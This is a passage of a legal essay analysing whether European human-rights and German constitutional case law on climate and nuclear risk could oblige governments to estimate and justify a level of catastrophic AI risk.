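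The German judges found a breach on a different ground. By letting people use up so much of the budget before 2030, the Act risked forcing drastic cuts on them later, and it didn't say clearly enough how emissions would fall after 2030. The estimate of the budget was too rough to prove that the limit was wrong, but it was good enough to show that the legislature needed a plan. The Strasbourg judges called the German reasoning convincing and cited paragraphs 215 to 229, which include both the uncertainties and the duty to take the estimates into account. Their own demand for a budget is probably also best read as a demand for a reasoned estimate rather than an exact one.

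The German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, but it doesn't mention a temperature. In *Neubauer*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht took the constitutional standard from the Paris goal that the legislature had written into the Act, and this standard would apply until the legislature openly replaced it. Judges elsewhere might similarly hold a government to an AI risk threshold that it had enacted. The German ruling depended on a constitutional article about the environment, which has no counterpart for AI, but a cautious government could still decide that it is safer not to enact a number.

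### What exists for AI

Two summits produced the closest thing to an accepted aim. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set their own thresholds, and 27 countries, including Switzerland, and the EU said they would work to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Neither government statement is a treaty or contains a figure, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not produce the thresholds governments had said they would work on. A claimant could use the statements to show that governments recognise the danger, but a government would correctly reply that promising to look for a limit is different from accepting one.

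The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must consider how severe and how probable the harm is, and whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. This helps a claimant, because it makes probability part of the Council of Europe's law on AI. But the treaty sets no maximum level of risk. It also gives states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, excludes national defence, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use. An AI system that escaped during development could therefore fall outside the treaty.

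HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for carrying out such assessments, is non-binding guidance. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm. They can use graded judgements, and they look at one AI system in its context, so the results don't add up to a national total.

The nearest equivalent to the IPCC for AI is the group behind the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its second edition in February 2026. They reviewed the evidence on misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, but did not estimate an overall probability of catastrophe. They reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Even if a national government knew how to calculate its share of a global figure, it would therefore have no such figure to start from.

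Methods for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe exist, but their results differ far more than estimates of warming per tonne of CO2. European and American legislators have enacted compute thresholds, and the EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess their risks. No legislature is known to have set a maximum probability of catastrophe. A court could therefore point to existing law if it wanted to require risk assessments, but it would have no known legislation to follow in setting a maximum probability.

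### The case for a duty

The argument for a duty can begin with the Court's general case-law instead of climate change. Under that case-law, which the Court summarised in paragraph 538(a), states must fit their rules to the activity, "particularly with regard to the level of risk potentially involved". A government that has never estimated the level of risk can't easily show that its rules match it. That paragraph doesn't forbid describing the level in words, but words are a poor way to track a danger that comes from many companies at once, because nobody can add up ten "moderate" risks.

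If the government replies that the data are too poor, that would justify a wide range but would be a weak excuse for having no estimate. Paragraph 539(c) lets a state decide without complete data as long as it evaluates the likely harm in advance, and the Court faulted Switzerland for not even attempting a figure. A government could, for example, publish an estimate that the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack killing at least 1,000 people is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, and explain how it reached those figures. The estimate would be easy to criticise, but the government could show that it had tried to quantify the risk.

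A claimant would also have to show that the danger was foreseeable, because states have to act on risks they know or ought to know about. This is probably the easiest part of the case. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added more specific warnings about cyberattacks and weapons when they assessed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5. Some critics think companies exaggerate the power of their products to impress investors, which is a reason to check the warnings, but a government could hardly claim that it had never received any.

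Under paragraph 538(g), how much a state must do depends on where a threat comes from and how far anyone can reduce it. Unlike an earthquake, frontier AI is deliberately built by a few companies that a government can regulate. A government's argument that courts may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden would be a weak objection to a duty to make an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute needed only 68 people for its pandemic estimates, and a government could afford to repeat that every year.

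A more serious difficulty is that many of the leading developers are American, and the United States is not a party to the Convention. Britain and France are, and Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris. Every member state can also regulate what companies sell to its residents. In *Neubauer*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that Germany had to act even though it emitted only 2% of the world's CO2, partly because a country that depends on others' cooperation mustn't give them reasons to withhold it. This reasoning is less persuasive for AI. Each tonne of CO2 that Germany doesn't emit reduces warming slightly, but if Germany keeps an American model off its market, an attacker abroad can still use it against Germans. A small state might therefore have a duty to estimate a risk that it can do little to limit, although it could still prepare hospitals and power companies for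 an attack.

### Reactors, gas terminals and a particle collider

The Strasbourg judges dealt with small probabilities of very large accidents long before the climate case, and they mostly left them to governments. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near the Mühleberg nuclear plant wanted a court to hear their objections to its new operating licence. The judges ruled against them by twelve votes to eight because the residents hadn't shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and, above all, imminent danger. Neighbours of the Beznau plant lost in the same way in *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), where the Court added that each state should decide how best to regulate nuclear power through its own democratic process.

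Both cases were about the right to a court hearing under Article 6, so they don't determine what protection Article 8 requires. They show how hard it is to bring a claim about a danger that is remote and shared with everyone else. In the climate judgment the Court relaxed the test of imminence for Article 6, but it had in mind future harm that is highly probable or virtually certain unless governments act. Heatwaves already kill people, but an AI catastrophe with a probability of 1% a year would not meet that description, and a claim about AI seems most likely to fail on this point.

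People who haven't yet suffered harm face a similar obstacle under any article. The Court normally examines a violation only after it has happened, which would be too late in the case of extinction. It accepts claims about future harm only in highly exceptional circumstances, and the claimant must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation will affect them personally. The Swiss association avoided this test by suing on behalf of others, a route that may not be open outside climate cases.

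*Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012) is more encouraging for a claimant. Two residents of Milford Haven, in Wales, feared that an accident involving gas tankers could cause an explosion near their homes. No accident had happened, but the Court held that Article 8 applied because the dangerous effects they might face were closely enough linked to their private lives and homes. They still lost, because Britain had detailed rules for gas terminals, the responsible authorities had studied the hazards, and the judges saw no reason to overrule them. A government that had carefully assessed the dangers of frontier AI could expect to win in the same way, whether or not it had set a limit, but the case would be much less helpful to one that had made no assessment.

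The best argument against a fixed number comes from Germany's constitutional court. In its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, about a new type of nuclear reactor, the court held that a state can't be expected to rule out every danger with absolute certainty, since it could then license almost no technology. It said citizens have to live with the risk that remains beyond the threshold of what it called practical reason. The court also approved a law that required precautions in line with the current state of science and technology but gave no numbers. It reasoned that rigid safety standards could hold back both technical progress and the protection of people's rights. The history of compute thresholds supports this to some extent, because developers can train more capable models every year with the same number of operations.

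But *Kalkar* is of limited help to AI developers. Citizens have to accept only the risk that remains after engineers, using the best available knowledge, have practically ruled out an accident. Nobody can say that engineers have done this for frontier AI. Even the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the American benchmark for reactor core damage, an event that may not kill anyone. In *Neubauer*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht also cited *Kalkar* for two duties that favour a claimant. Legislators may have to minimise a severe risk, and they must keep the law up to date with science.

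In 2010, the same court refused to hear a complaint that Germany should act against the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The complainant feared that the machine would create black holes and destroy the Earth. The judges replied that a complainant must explain how an alleged disaster could happen, however large it would be, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics isn't an explanation. Otherwise, people could stop any research by warning of a large enough disaster.

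A vague claim that AI will kill everyone would probably fail for this reason. A claim about attacks on power grids or engineered viruses would be much stronger, because researchers have described the steps involved and some developers restrict their own models to prevent such attacks. Several AI companies have also publicly said their technology could be catastrophic, whereas the physicists running the CERN experiment said it was safe. A claimant would do best to choose one specific danger and state how much harm it involves.

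Another reason to apply the older cases to AI comes from paragraph 540, where the Court said that it had to adapt its usual principles because climate change differed from the "isolated sources" of harm it had dealt with before. A government could argue that an AI model is an isolated source, since one company makes it and a regulator can inspect it. That seems right for a single release, and the Court's summary of its older case-law doesn't mention a duty to set a numerical limit. The climate comparison works better for the combined risk from all developers, because no company's own assessment covers that risk and only a government, or several together, can track the total.

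### Is a limit an aim or a means?

If a court did require a number for AI, it is unclear how strictly it would check the number a government chose. In climate policy, states have little latitude in choosing their aims but a lot in choosing their means, and lawyers disagree about whether a carbon budget is an aim or a means.

In *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation*, the law professor Chris Hilson (2024) distinguishes two kinds of carbon budget. The first, used in Britain, caps emissions to keep the country on course for a target it has set itself. The second starts from what the whole world can still emit and gives each country a fair share. Hilson thinks the Court probably meant the first kind, because it associated setting budgets with a wide margin of appreciation. A state would then only have to calculate the emissions its own plans allow. But he suspects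 the judges may have left the wording open on purpose, so that a later court could ask for more.

Jackson and Kelleher take the opposite view in their Verfassungsblog article. They use an Irish example to show that a target for a single year does not limit total emissions. They therefore conclude that a budget is itself an aim and that states have little latitude in setting it. They see the means as decisions such as how to clean up power stations, farming and transport. They also argue that the budget has to be a fair share of what the world can emit within the 1.5 °C limit.

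They have the better argument about the climate, but the judgment's wording is closer to Hilson's reading. In paragraph 572, just before criticising the lack of a budget, the Court repeated that states have wide latitude over the methods that determine the details of their climate policy. It also declined to say which way of sharing the global budget was right.

For AI, a maximum probability of catastrophe is an aim, because it determines how much danger people have to live with. Compute caps and most capability thresholds are means of achieving that aim. If the court treated AI as it treated climate change, it would review a probability ceiling more strictly than the other limits. But the court reduced states' latitude over climate aims largely because of a general consensus and the commitments states had accepted. Without a similar consensus and commitments on AI, judges would have to decide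 how many deaths are tolerable and at what probability, which is the decision they are least equipped to make and one they avoided even for heatwaves.

### What has counted as a number so far

In October 2025 the Court decided a case that more closely resembles the release of an AI model. *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* concerned ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea, which Norway had granted in 2016 without fully assessing the emissions from burning whatever companies found. The Court held that before a state authorises production, it must make such an assessment in good time and use the best available science. The assessment must quantify the expected emissions, including those from fuel burned abroad, and consider whether they are compatible with the state's climate obligations. The state must also consult the public while all options are still open. Norway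 won because it could still take these steps before allowing anyone to produce oil.

This is a duty to calculate the effects of one project before approving it, and it sets no limit on the result. It would suit AI better than a national budget would, although the calculation would be harder. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2, so burning a field's 500 million barrels would release about 200 million tonnes. An assessor has no such conversion factor for a new AI model and could give only a range of probabilities for a stated harm. Timing would also matter more. Norway could put off the full assessment because it still had another decision to make, but once a company lets people download a model, there is no later stage at which to stop it.

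The supervision of the Swiss case also suggests what might be enough. Swissinfo reported that in March 2025 the Committee of Ministers was still asking about Switzerland's method. By September, the Committee noted in its decision on the European Court of Human Rights judgment that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". The figure corresponded to the measures and timetable the country had already adopted.

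The applicants' side had told the Committee that this was not a real budget. The *Statement on the Approach Used by Switzerland* (2025) objects that the Swiss government did not start with a global budget for a given temperature and chance of success, apply any rule for sharing one out, or explain its choice of starting year. The *Rule 9.2 Communication from NGOs* (2025) argues that an equivalent method must still reflect equity and each country's capabilities. In *The Trouble with Carbon Budgets, Offsets and Removals in Climate Litigation*, Bluwstein (2026) partly blames the judges, who in his view created an "implementation paradox" by endorsing a national budget while avoiding the questions of carbon offsets and removals.

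The governments on the Committee may have to comply with similar judgments themselves, so they have an interest in not asking for too much. A court could be stricter, but Hilson's modest reading has prevailed so far, and Switzerland satisfied this part of the judgment with a figure that describes its own plans. A government could similarly add up AI companies' own risk estimates and publish the total without saying whether it was acceptable or checking whether it was accurate.

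### Which limits could count as quantification "or otherwise"

A state may choose its own method, but the resulting quantity must be consistent with the overall climate goal, so that an outsider can compare what the government allows with its stated aim. An equivalent number for AI would have to make the same comparison possible.

| Form | What it measures | Could a court require it? |
|---|---|---|
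| Maximum probability of a stated harm | The danger itself | Very unlikely without an agreed aim |
| Capability tiers | What one model can do | Unlikely, but a state could offer them as part of its method |
| Compute cap | One cause of the danger | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Published estimate, with reasons | The risk that the state is allowing | The most plausible of the four |

Of the possible AI limits, a compute cap most resembles a limit on tonnes of emissions, but it has no fixed total and no stable link to harm. A court that ordered a cap would also be choosing the means, which the Strasbourg judges say is not their job. A state that chose its own cap would have to explain why that amount of computation was safe enough and revise the cap as training methods improved.

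Capability tiers are closer to the harm but often aren't quantities. A company can use a tier described as "meaningful help to a novice" to decide when to act, but the public learns very little from it about how much danger remains. A government could get closer to an equivalent by setting measurable tiers itself and publishing the estimate of risk behind each one. The tiers in the EU's code of practice would not be enough on their own, because companies define them and decide which risks are acceptable.

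A maximum probability would allow the clearest comparison, but it would go further than what the Court required of Switzerland, which only had to quantify a cause of the danger. *Neubauer* suggests that a court would have better grounds for enforcing such a limit if a legislature had already adopted one.

That leaves a duty to publish an estimate and justify it, which several rulings support. Britain won *Hardy and Maile* because its authorities had studied the danger. In *Greenpeace Nordic* the Court wanted figures before a state approved a project, and in *Neubauer* the German judges insisted that legislators take account of uncertain figures. The European Court of Human Rights also requires states to give people the information they need to assess risks to their lives and health. To meet these standards, a government would specify the harm, its minimum size and the period covered. It would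 give a range for all developers combined, list the dangers left out, and explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It could withhold details that would help an attacker.

Judges could check whether a government had consulted independent people, answered the main objections and revised its estimate after an incident, but not whether the figure was right. A government that wanted a low figure could probably find an expert to supply one. Even if the government set no maximum, publishing an estimate would oblige it to justify its rules. If it announced that an AI-assisted attack killing at least 1,000 people had a 2% chance of happening each year, then left its rules unchanged, it would have to explain to a court how those rules matched the level of risk.
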